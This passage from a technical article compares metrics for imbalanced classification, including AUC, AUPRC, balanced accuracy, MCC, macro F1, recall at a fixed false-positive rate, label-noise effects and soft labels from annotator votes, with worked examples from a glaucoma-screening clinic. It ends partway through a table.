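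Many authors also object that AUC looks misleadingly high on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues answer that when choosing between models, it only matters which model scores higher, not how high the scores are. That is right for model selection, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a classifier at all is judging one score on its own, and an AUC of 0.95 may well mislead it.

Choosing between the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) often changes which model scores best. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks, using test sets with one positive for every ten negatives. On many of the networks, AUC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently.

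AUPRC remains a good choice when users focus on the highest-scoring cases, false positives are expensive, and fairness between groups is not a concern. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for expensive laboratory trials, where only the most promising will be tested. If the number of trials is known, precision among that many top-ranked molecules is a more direct measure. They recommend AUC for early cancer screening, where the mistakes that matter are positives with low scores, and for comparisons made before anyone knows how serious each type of error is. The clinic is also screening for disease, but its capacity is limited, so the top of the ranking matters most. Positives are rare in all these cases, so their rarity cannot be the reason to choose one area over the other.

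### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. For the clinic's classifier it is (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%, at any prevalence. A classifier that flags no one scores 50%, as does one that flags everyone, so balanced accuracy doesn't reward ignoring the rare class. It also ranks classifiers correctly under some kinds of label noise.

Balanced accuracy can penalise false alarms too lightly when positives are rare. Flagging one more case, with probability s of being positive, adds on average s divided by the number of positives to recall, and (1 − s) divided by the number of negatives to the false-positive rate. The gain in recall is larger only if s exceeds the prevalence, π, so with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is the prevalence. The clinic would flag every eye with more than a 1% chance of disease,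 which is reasonable if flagged patients get a quick second look, but far too low a threshold for surgery.

At the setting with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the clinic's second classifier also has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. It finds 15 more patients than the first classifier but raises 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra patient. The two scores are equal because healthy eyes outnumber diseased ones by 99 to 1, so balanced accuracy gives one missed patient the same weight as 99 false alarms.

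### Matthews correlation

MCC is the ordinary correlation between labels and flags when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and flagging patients at random scores about 0. For the clinic's classifier, the numerator is 80 × 9,405 − 495 × 20 = 742,500 and the denominator is about 2,316,000, so MCC is 0.32. The setting that adds 99 false alarms for each extra patient it detects has the same balanced accuracy but a lower MCC of 0.18.

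Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) give the main argument for Matthews correlation in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. A high MCC guarantees that four rates are all high: recall, precision, the share of negatives left unflagged, and the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. A high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of them, and a high F1 only two. Unlike F1, MCC also stays the same if the two class labels are swapped. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends MCC for imbalanced data for similar reasons.

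Chicco and Jurman (2023) go further in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, proposing MCC as the standard measure for all two-class problems. They trained models on three sets of medical records. On the hepatitis C records, AUC was 0.781, which they say a reader would take for a very good result, but precision was close to zero and MCC was 0.135. Their earlier paper, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, was more cautious and advised people with no fixed threshold to check both AUC and AUPRC.

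The earlier advice is better. Chicco and Jurman calculate MCC at a threshold of 0.5, while AUC covers every threshold. A model can rank patients perfectly but score them all below 0.5, so that it flags nobody and its MCC is 0. A low MCC at 0.5 may therefore come from the threshold, which is easy to change. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* lists independence from both thresholds and class proportions among AUC's advantages.

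MCC also depends heavily on prevalence. With recall fixed at the clinic's 80% and the false-positive rate at 5%, MCC is 0.76 when half the cases are positive, 0.68 at 10%, 0.32 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.1%. Chicco and Jurman themselves show that it approaches zero as positives become rarer, whatever the two rates are. Chicco and colleagues describe a test that catches 100 of 101 positives and raises 5,000 false alarms among 99,900 negatives. Its MCC is 0.136, although a flagged person is 19 times more likely to have the disease than before the test. They warn against taking such a value to mean that the test is close to guessing, and against comparing MCCs from datasets with different prevalences.

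*Mind your prevalence!* shows how that comparison can go wrong within a single project. A model with a recall of 68% and a false-positive rate of 15% has an MCC of 0.52. When its developers restrict it to the kinds of case it handles best, recall rises to 71% and the false-positive rate falls to 11%. But MCC drops to 0.38, because prevalence is 90% among the remaining cases, up from 60%.

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) concludes from experiments that MCC does not suit imbalanced data. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, adds that errors in the reference labels can give a fairly high MCC to a classifier no better than a coin toss, which undermines the guarantee about the four rates.

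In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) examine what happens when developers use MCC to set the threshold. They simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping bell-shaped classes and lowered the prevalence from 30% to 1% without changing the distribution within each class. Recall at the threshold that maximised MCC fell from 77% to 32%. Recall also fell under two versions of the F-score, from 87% to 43% for one that gives more weight to recall and from 61% to 18% for one that gives more weight to precision. They conclude that these measures favour classifiers that ignore the rare class.

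That conclusion depends on where the prevalence comes from. In the same simulation, the best probability threshold for MCC fell from 43% to 17%, so the rule flagged cases at lower probabilities. Recall dropped anyway because fewer positives had high probabilities. If the harms of a miss and a false alarm stay the same, the right threshold doesn't change, and recall should fall even faster. The criticism is much stronger when researchers choose the numbers of positives and negatives, as in studies that recruit patients and healthy volunteers separately, because the prevalence and any threshold tuned to it are then arbitrary.

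### Macro F1

With several classes, people often use macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores calculated by treating each class in turn as the positive one. For the clinic, macro F1 is 60.5%, the average of 23.7% for diseased eyes and 97.3% for healthy ones. A classifier that never flagged anyone would get 49.7%, all of it from the healthy class.

Another score with the same name takes the harmonic mean of two averages, precision over the classes and recall over the classes. For the clinic's classifier this gives 68.9%, eight percentage points more than the first version gives for the same decisions. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, notes that the gap can reach 50 points. One team in a language-processing competition tuned its system for the first version and later learned that the organisers had used the second.

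Opitz read 42 papers in which organisers of such competitions described their tasks and rules. Macro F1 was the most common measure. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their measure, and only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for choosing it. Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the classes were imbalanced, and 73.8% gave none or appealed to custom. Imbalance is a weak argument because it doesn't determine how the score should handle the imbalance. If the aim is to treat all classes equally whatever their frequency, average recall is suitable but macro F1 is not, because F1 includes precision, and the precision for one class depends on how common the others are. With two classes, average recall is the same as balanced accuracy.

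The choice of metric can decide which system wins a contest. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, two systems tied for first place with an average recall of 68.1%. One had a recall of 88% in one class and 51% in another. The system in fifth place had a higher accuracy than either winner and a recall between 64% and 70% in every class. Opitz suggests that organisers who cannot justify a single measure should report several and accept more than one winner.

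### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

When users know roughly how many false alarms they can tolerate, they can fix the false-positive rate and compare classifiers by their recall at that rate. For example, they can find the threshold that only 1% of negatives exceed and report the share of positives above it. This measures performance only at the part of the ROC curve that matters to them.

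A model with a high AUC can still have poor recall at a low false-positive rate. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 22% at 0.1%. With an AUC of 0.99, recall is 83% and 58% at those rates, so two models with excellent AUCs may differ greatly in recall.

Measuring a very low false alarm rate requires many negatives. The clinic has 9,900 healthy eyes, so a rate of 0.1% allows about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make the count seven or thirteen. Five hundred negatives would be too few to measure that rate at all. The threshold should be chosen on different cases from those used in the final test, and even then it may not carry over to another hospital's photographs. Fixing the rule in advance did not prevent the glaucoma classifier from flagging 59% of healthy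 eyes.

Even at a fixed false-positive rate, precision falls as positives become rarer. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, therefore limit the share of flagged cases that are false positives, with fraud and money laundering in mind. They find the highest possible recall under each limit and average these recalls over all limits from 0 to 100%.

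By their own definitions, this average equals AUPRC, though they present it as an alternative. The average adds up recall at each level of precision, and AUPRC adds up precision at each level of recall, so both give the area under the same curve. Their partial version is more useful because it averages only over limits up to a chosen maximum. A bank that will accept at most one false flag in five can therefore leave out higher limits.

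### Newer work on anomalies and very rare events

Prevalence varies especially widely in anomaly detection, the search for unusual cases such as faulty parts or failing sensors. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists standard test sets in which anomalies make up from 0.19% to 90% of the data. The 90% comes from a popular test that treats one class of images as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.90 on that test.

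Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. Average AUPRC and F1 rose with the share of anomalies, while average AUC and MCC stayed at chance level. But at extreme ratios, AUC varied so much that a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. F1 and MCC usually stayed close to their averages. The paper doesn't recommend one metric, and its results are most useful as a reference for what guessing would score. It rescales MCC to run from 0 to 1, so the clinic's 0.32 has to be converted to 0.66 before comparing it with these results.

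Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes new measures for events such as loan defaults and financial crises. The complaint is that maximising F1, MCC or accuracy pushes the threshold towards always or never raising the alarm as events become rarer. A "rare-event-stable" measure keeps the trade-off between recall and the false-positive rate finite however rare the event is. The main example is:

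M = recall / (α × false-positive rate + 1 − α)

The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value penalises false alarms more. In simulations with prevalences from 1% down to one in a million, thresholds and model rankings stayed stable under these measures. On credit data, these measures gave cut-offs between 4% and 9%. Nikolopoulos lists balanced accuracy as unstable, but it meets the paper's condition for stability because it always gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false-positive rate.

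The ranking then depends on α. With α = 0.5, the clinic's classifier scores 1.52 and the setting with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20% scores 1.58. With α = 0.9, the scores are 5.52 and 3.39, so the order reverses. Nikolopoulos also accepts that if the harm from each miss and each false alarm is fixed, then under standard decision theory a classifier should raise fewer alarms as events become rarer. The case for stable measures depends on the harm from a miss growing in proportion as the event becomes rarer. That may be true of a banking crisis, but a missed case of glaucoma does a patient the same harm whether the disease affects one person in a hundred or one in a thousand.

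## What do contradictory labels do to the scores, especially when positives are rare?

So far, we have assumed that the clinic's 100 diseased eyes and 9,900 healthy ones are labeled correctly, so a perfect classifier could score 100% on every measure. Contradictory labels make this impossible, and when positives are also rare, even the best possible model can score so badly that it looks useless.

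### The highest score any model can reach

Suppose a group of inputs that a model cannot tell apart are labeled positive with probability p. Predicting positive is correct with probability p, and predicting negative is correct with probability 1 − p, so over many cases no model can exceed an accuracy of max(p, 1 − p) on this group. The maximum accuracy on a whole test set is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all its cases.

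Take 10,000 cases of two kinds. Low-risk cases are positive 2% of the time and high-risk cases 40% of the time.

| | Cases | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 580 | 9,420 |

A model that estimates both probabilities exactly is most accurate when it flags no cases, because neither probability exceeds 50%. It is then right on 9,420 cases, or 94.2%, the same as a model that ignores its inputs and flags no cases. This tie occurs whenever no kind of input is positive more than half the time, which is common when positives are rare.

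Expected AUC is highest when inputs are ranked by their probability of being positive. Suppose two inputs have probabilities p and q of being positive. Ranking the first one higher earns credit when it is positive and the other is negative, which has probability p(1 − q). The opposite order earns credit with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the input more likely to be positive should rank higher. In the example, 65% of all positive-negative pairs consist of a high-risk positive and a low-risk negative, which the model orders correctly. Another 33% are ties between two cases with the same risk, which count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.81.

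Flagging all the high-risk cases gives the highest F1. It produces 400 true positives, 600 false positives and 180 false negatives, so F1 is 800 / 1,580, or 0.51, and accuracy falls to 92.2%.

No model with the same inputs can beat these scores, except by luck in a small test set. The model is still useful, because someone with time to check 1,000 cases would find 400 positives by following it and about 58 by choosing at random. A reviewer who saw an F1 of 0.51, and an accuracy no better than that of never flagging, would probably ask for a better model, but only new information about the cases could raise the best achievable scores.

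### Estimating the ceiling from annotators' votes

Real test sets don't include true probabilities, but if several annotators labelled each case, their votes provide an estimate. Inoshita (2026) tried to calculate ceilings this way in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains 57,828 texts that annotators labelled by emotion. Inoshita graded predictions against the label of one annotator chosen at random. If 60% of annotators would call a text "joy" and no other label is more popular, the best guess is "joy" and the unavoidable error is 40%.

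GoEmotions has only 3.4 annotators per text on average, which makes the unavoidable error hard to estimate. Suppose three annotators label each of the high-risk cases above, and each says "positive" with probability 40%. All three agree 28% of the time, and the estimated unavoidable error is then zero. The rest of the time they split two to one, and the estimate is one third. The average estimate is therefore 24%, while the true unavoidable error is 40%.

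Statisticians have corrections for this bias, but they give different results. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated unavoidable error was 25.8% when taking the votes at face value and 39.1% with an estimator designed for small samples. Attributing some of the disagreement to careless annotators reduced the face-value estimate to 19.7%. The tested classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time, so depending on the method, it either had a lot of room to improve or had already reached the limit.

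To avoid using the same votes twice, Inoshita then estimated the ceiling from half of each text's annotators and graded the classifier against the other half. The unavoidable part ranged from 38% to 103% of the classifier's error. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had done better than the highest possible score, so the estimate behind it is probably too high. The only conclusion that held in every variation was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. Cautious estimates for classifiers of offensiveness and irony were similar, at 41% and 36%.

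Even that claim depends on what counts as the right answer. A majority vote is more predictable than a single annotator's label. If each label in the two-kind example were the majority of three independent votes, the accuracy ceiling would rise from 94.2% to 96.4%, so a ceiling calculated for one way of making labels doesn't apply to another. Inoshita doesn't estimate a ceiling for AUC and gives only a reference value for F1.

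### What wrong labels do to AUC and balanced accuracy

Label noise is a different problem, because a right label exists and the test set has the wrong one. A perfect model is then possible, but the test marks it down. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out by how much. Let α be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and β the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Then:

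Measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

Counting pairs is the quickest way to derive this. Draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random, and write A for the true AUC. There are four possibilities:

| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
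| negative | positive | αβ | 1 − A |
| negative | negative | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| positive | positive | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives the formula. The halves appear because two random cases from the same true class are equally likely to be ranked in either order. This requires that labelling errors within each class not depend on the input, so that a mislabelled negative scores like any other negative and a mislabelled positive like any other positive.

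Balanced accuracy follows the same formula. If the true recall is r and the true false-positive rate is f, the measured recall is (1 − α)r + αf and the measured false-positive rate is βr + (1 − β)f. The gap between the measured rates is (1 − α − β)(r − f), and measured balanced accuracy is one half plus half that gap.

Noise therefore pulls both scores towards 0.5 by the same factor for every model. As long as α + β is below 1, the better model still has the higher expected score, so it can be identified without knowing α or β. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only multiples of balanced error keep this property under every combination of noise and prevalence.

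The result also helps with training. Menon and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives in training data, then tested the models on clean labels. AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits and from 0.975 to 0.951 on spam.

### Why rare positives make the damage worse

Suppose graders mislabel 20% of the clinic's diseased eyes and 1% of its healthy ones. Of the 100 diseased eyes, 80 keep the right label. Of the 9,900 healthy eyes, 99 are labelled "diseased". That makes 179 labelled positives, of which 99, or 55%, are wrong. Only 20 of the 9,821 labelled negatives, or 0.2%, are wrong. On these labels, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.445 × 0.95 + 0.278 = 0.70.

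The same two error rates do very different damage at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Share of labelled positives that are wrong | Measured AUC when the true AUC is 0.95 | Measured AUC of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 55% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

AUC's great advantage under imbalance was that prevalence alone did not change it. With a fixed rate of labelling errors, that is no longer true. (The 50% row is slightly worse than the 10% row because missed positives then make up 17% of the labelled negatives.)

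At low prevalence, false positive labels distort the measured AUC much more than missed positives do. Correcting the 20 missed positives would raise it only from 0.70 to 0.73, while correcting the 99 false positive labels would raise it to 0.949. The false positive labels are also much easier to find, because they are all among the 179 cases labelled positive, while the missed positives are scattered among the 9,821 labelled negative. A team with little time to check labels should start with the labelled positives.

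Noise also makes small differences harder to detect. An AUC gap of 0.02 between two classifiers shrinks to 0.009, while the standard error of each AUC rises from about 0.015 to about 0.022 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The better model still scores higher on average, but it may well score lower on a single test set.

### Accuracy and F1 can reverse the order

Accuracy, by contrast, can rank classifiers in the wrong order when labels are noisy. In the clinic with noisy labels, flagging a diseased eye counts as correct 80% of the time and as an error 20% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.6 correct answers. A false alarm loses an average of 0.98. Consider a classifier that finds 80 of the 100 diseased eyes and raises 60 false alarms. Its true accuracy is 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for never flagging. Measured against the noisy labels, its accuracy is 98.1%, compared with 98.2% for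 never flagging, so the better classifier appears worse. If both classes had the same label error rate, and that rate were below one half, the gain from finding a positive and the loss from a false alarm would shrink by the same proportion, and the order would stay correct.

F1 can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose one classifier finds 50 diseased eyes with no false alarms, and another finds 80 with 100 false alarms. Their true F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57, but measured against the noisy labels they are 0.35 and 0.36, which reverses their order. The extra positive labels make both classifiers appear to miss most of the disease, but this lowers F1 less for the classifier that flags more cases.

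Anyone who knows the noise rates can undo these distortions by converting the measured error rates back into true ones. Menon and colleagues also propose estimating the noise rates from the model's own probabilities. If some inputs are certainly positive, a well-fitted model of the noisy labels should give them a probability of 1 minus the share of positives that are mislabeled. Similarly, the lowest probability should equal the share of negatives that are mislabeled. The method fails if no input is certain. In the two-kind example, every label is correct, but the highest probability is 40% and the lowest is 2%, so the method would estimate that 60% of positives and 2% of negatives were mislabeled.

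Kulatilleke and Samarakoon (2022), in *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior*, simulated rare positives with wrong labels, a combination typical of fraud detection. They generated 10,000 labels with between 50% and 0.01% frauds, assumed a classifier that reproduced them perfectly, and then reversed a growing share of labels, either in both classes or among the frauds only. With balanced classes, all eight scores they plotted fell roughly in a straight line as the error rate rose. As frauds became rarer, the scores became less informative, and accuracy hardly changed with errors among the frauds. They write that at 0.1% frauds, every score distinguished poorly between classifiers.

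They conclude that no score is clearly best, but then recommend F1, followed by the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. Their simulation gives little support for that choice. The two settings where fraud is rarest contain ten frauds and one fraud, so a single reversed label can change a score enormously. They also use the same procedure to simulate annotators' mistakes and classifiers' mistakes. That is harmless for accuracy and F1, which stay the same if labels and predictions are swapped, but not for AUC. When 0.1% of cases are frauds, a classifier that gets 1% of each class wrong has an AUC of 0.99, while a perfect classifier graded against labels that are wrong for 1% of each class has an AUC of about 0.55.

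### When the errors depend on the input

The noise formulas assume that every case within a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. But human graders usually make more mistakes on hard cases, as the conflicts in the glaucoma collection suggest.

An example with seven eyes shows the danger. Two are diseased (D), four are healthy and ordinary (h), and one is healthy but has an unusual shape that graders mistake for disease (L). The graders therefore label three eyes as diseased.

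| Ranking, highest score first | True AUC | AUC against the graders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: D h D h h h L | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Model B: L D D h h h h | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Model A is better, but Model B gets a perfect score because it makes the same mistake as the graders. The noise formula would have predicted measured AUCs of 0.77 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B, which is the correct order. The formula fails because neither model scores the mislabelled eye like a random healthy eye. Adding more eyes in the same proportions would not help.

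*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) examines what still holds under this kind of noise. Suppose an input's label is wrong with probability e, whichever class it belongs to, and e is below one half for every input. If the input's true probability of being positive is p, its probability of being labelled positive is (1 − 2e)p + e, which is above one half exactly when p is. The classifier with the best accuracy on noisy labels therefore also has the best accuracy on clean ones.

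When the rate of labelling errors varies between inputs, the classifier with the best balanced accuracy or AUC on the noisy labels may not be the best on the true labels. For example, an input with a 2% chance of being positive and a 10% error rate has an 11.6% chance of a positive label, while an input with a 10% chance of being positive and no labelling errors has a 10% chance. The best ranking for the noisy labels therefore puts the first input above the second, even though the second is more likely to be positive. AUC avoids this problem if labelling errors are most common where the true probability is near one half and become rarer on both sides, and if the difference between the two classes' error rates meets a technical condition.

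These guarantees cover only the best possible model. Even accuracy can rank two imperfect models in the wrong order. Suppose one model is wrong on ten cases that annotators always label correctly, and another is wrong on 15 cases that annotators mislabel 40% of the time. On average, getting those 15 cases wrong produces nine measured errors, while getting them right produces six. The second model's mistakes therefore add only three errors to its measured total, compared with ten for the first, so the second model looks better.

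### Label errors in benchmark test sets

How much this matters depends on how many labels are wrong and whether models share the annotators' habits. The most thorough evidence comes from ImageNet, where two relabellings each found at least 11% of the validation labels wrong. ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than one rare class, but it shows how errors can be concentrated in part of a dataset. Guo selected the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those for which the newer relabelling was conclusive, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object.

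Label errors are also concentrated in benchmarks that keep only the images models fail on, for a reason similar to the one for rare positives. The filtering removes most of the correctly labelled images but a smaller share of the mislabelled ones. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models only slightly. When Guo accepted only classes that annotators had found in the image, the order of 103 models stayed close to the original (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical), and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, partly because 13% of the predictions previously counted as correct had matched a label for an object that was not in the image, and these now counted as wrong.

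Credit of that kind can change which of two close models scores higher. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe the newer relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images, and a third of the images were found to show objects from more than one class. The paper compares EffNetV2, which learned from ImageNet's labels, with SigLIP2, which links images with text. EffNetV2 led by 87.1% to 85.8% on the original labels, but SigLIP2 led by 88.4% to 88.2% on the new ones.

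Part of the explanation is probably that EffNetV2 had learned ImageNet's mistakes. Among images with one valid label, EffNetV2 was slightly ahead where the original label was right and six points behind where it was wrong. But the new scoring, unlike the old, also accepts any valid label when an image has several. The annotators also saw suggestions from an image-text model while they worked, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced them. That could favour SigLIP2.

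Rankings have proved less stable in tests of systems that turn questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares rankings on part of the popular BIRD benchmark before and after correcting its annotation errors, and finds only a weak correlation between them. A second test set from the same source may not expose such a problem. *SALUS* (2026) finds that pairs of systems too close to separate statistically on BIRD's public development questions kept their order on its hidden test questions far more often than chance would predict. Labelling mistakes shared by both sets would explain this, but so would small, real differences between the systems.

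Errors can also spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answers in newer language model tests to older tests whose answers the builders copied unchanged. It also finds items that correcting the label cannot fix because they have no single best answer, such as questions with duplicate options.

### Are the standard scores still usable?

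When positives are rare and labels contradict each other, the standard scores stop working as absolute grades. A classifier with a measured AUC of 0.70 may have a true AUC of 0.95, and an F1 of 0.51 may be the highest achievable from the inputs.

When labels are noisy, a constant model, which gives every case the same score, is a more reliable baseline for AUC and balanced accuracy than for accuracy. Its AUC and balanced accuracy are 0.5 with or without noise. If the labelling errors don't depend on the input within each class, a measured AUC reliably above 0.5 therefore shows that a model ranks cases better than chance. Accuracy doesn't reveal a useful model's advantage in either of the main examples. In the two-kind example, the best possible model only matches the accuracy of never flagging, and in the clinic example, noisy labels make a useful classifier score lower than never flagging.

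Label noise can also leave comparisons with the ceiling unchanged. In the clinic with noisy labels, the classifier's AUC of 0.70 lies 90% of the way from 0.50 to the 0.72 that a perfect classifier would get. Its true AUC of 0.95 also lies 90% of the way from 0.50 to 1. The percentages match because the noise formula shrinks every distance from 0.5 by the same factor. They match even when uncertain cases keep the true ceiling below 1.

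Comparing a score with its ceiling requires an estimate of the ceiling. For label noise at low prevalence, careful checking of the labelled positives gives a good estimate of α, and β is usually too small to matter. When the cases themselves are uncertain, reasonable methods can give very different estimates, as they did for GoEmotions. If the label errors depend on the input, the distance between a score and the ceiling is not very informative. Model B, for example, reached an AUC of 1.00 by ranking a healthy eye above both diseased ones.

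## How can a model be scored when people disagree about the right label?

Two people can understand a remark equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Careful checking can't settle that disagreement the way it can correct a wrong label. Developers of classifiers for hate speech, emotion or harmful output face such disagreements constantly. They usually collect several votes on each case, keep the majority answer as the label and discard the other votes. The alternative is to keep all the votes and compare the model's predictions with them.

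### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators judge whether each of five comments is toxic:

| Comment | "Toxic" votes | Vote share, q | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | toxic |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | toxic |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | not toxic |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | not toxic |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | not toxic |

After the majority vote, comment 2 looks as clear-cut as comment 1, and comments 3 and 4 look as harmless as comment 5.

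Majority voting can remove every "toxic" vote from the final labels. If two of five annotators object to all 100 comments about their religion and the other three object to none, 40% of the votes are "toxic" but none of the majority labels are. A model that never flags anything would then score 100% accuracy against those labels. If each annotator instead objected independently 40% of the time, about 32% of the comments would get a "toxic" majority. If they objected 10% of the time, fewer than 1% would. Majority voting therefore tends to make a rare class even rarer, unless the positive votes fall on the same comments.

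Other ways of merging votes distort them differently. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants mark the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They merged the labels by counting an emotion as present if any assistant chose it. This keeps minority readings, but an emotion chosen by one assistant counts as much as one chosen by all three. Under that rule, four of the five comments above would be labeled toxic.

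### Comparing scores with vote shares

The vote share q is a soft label. If the model's score s is a probability, cross-entropy measures how well it fits the votes:

Cross-entropy = −[q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]

For comment 3, a score of 0.4 gives the lowest possible value, 0.67, and a score of 0.05 gives 1.23. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches zero, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate the average. The lowest possible value is zero for a unanimous comment and rises with disagreement, so a perfect model gets a worse average on a test set with more disagreement. Subtracting each comment's minimum removes this effect and gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero whenever s equals q.

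In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for training on vote shares instead of majority labels. They used both measures to compare otherwise identical models trained each way on three datasets. Training on vote shares reduced the KL divergence by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the dataset with 100 votes per case and did not change significantly on the other two.

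The organisers of Learning With Disagreements, a series of competitions for models of this kind, used cross-entropy in the first two editions and dropped it in the third. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier work had found cross-entropy's behaviour counterintuitive and had favoured distances such as the Manhattan distance for two-class tasks. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, taken class by class. If 40% of annotators say "toxic" and the model predicts 30%, the difference is 0.1 for each class, so the distance is 0.2.

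Soft accuracy measures how much the distributions overlap by adding up the smaller share in each class, which here gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Soft accuracy always equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank models identically. For rating scales, the organisers chose the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move. If every annotator rates a reply 6 for sarcasm, predicting 5 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and predicting 1 gives a distance of 5, while the Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

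The Manhattan distance can favor the wrong prediction when positive votes are rare and each case has only a few votes. Suppose 10% of people would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and five people vote on each one. In 59% of cases, none of the five says "toxic". A model that correctly predicts 10% every time has an average distance of 0.24, while a model that always predicts zero scores better, at 0.20. The median vote share minimizes this distance, and here it is zero, so the metric again favors ignoring the minority view. Average cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model predicts the correct 10%.

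Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, point out that a model that predicts about 0.5 for everything looks accurate on contested cases, because their vote shares are also near 0.5. They therefore also check whether the model's predictions are more uncertain where annotators are more divided, and whether its probabilities match the vote shares on average.

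In one study, five annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. They disagreed on 37% of the tweets. Macro F1 stayed near 0.67 for the fine-tuned models, and increasing the training set from 300 tweets to 1,334 changed it by less than two points.

Pastor and Oostdijk then trained a model to predict how the five votes would split. It estimates a leaning and a confidence in that leaning, so it can distinguish a tweet that will divide readers from one for which it has little evidence. Its macro F1 was 0.675, compared with 0.671 for a model trained on plain vote shares, but its calibration error against the votes was 0.017 rather than 0.114, and its Manhattan distance was 13% smaller. F1 barely changed even though the predictions fit the votes much better, although the exact figures are uncertain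 because the test set had only 148 tweets.

The two kinds of measure can also favour different models. On the Hemingway sentences, a model trained on the merged labels had a higher macro F1 than a model trained on vote shares weighted by the strength of each emotion (0.616 against 0.607), but the second model had a better (lower) cross-entropy (0.548 against 0.681). Ohman and Koufakou ran each model only once, so the small difference in F1 may be chance.

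### Expected confusion counts

Metrics computed from a classifier's decisions, such as F1, can also use the votes if each case adds fractions to the confusion matrix instead of a whole count. A flagged comment adds q to the true positives and 1 − q to the false positives. An unflagged comment adds q to the false negatives and 1 − q to the true negatives.

Suppose classifier A flags comments 1 and 2, and classifier B flags comments 1 to 4:

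| | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
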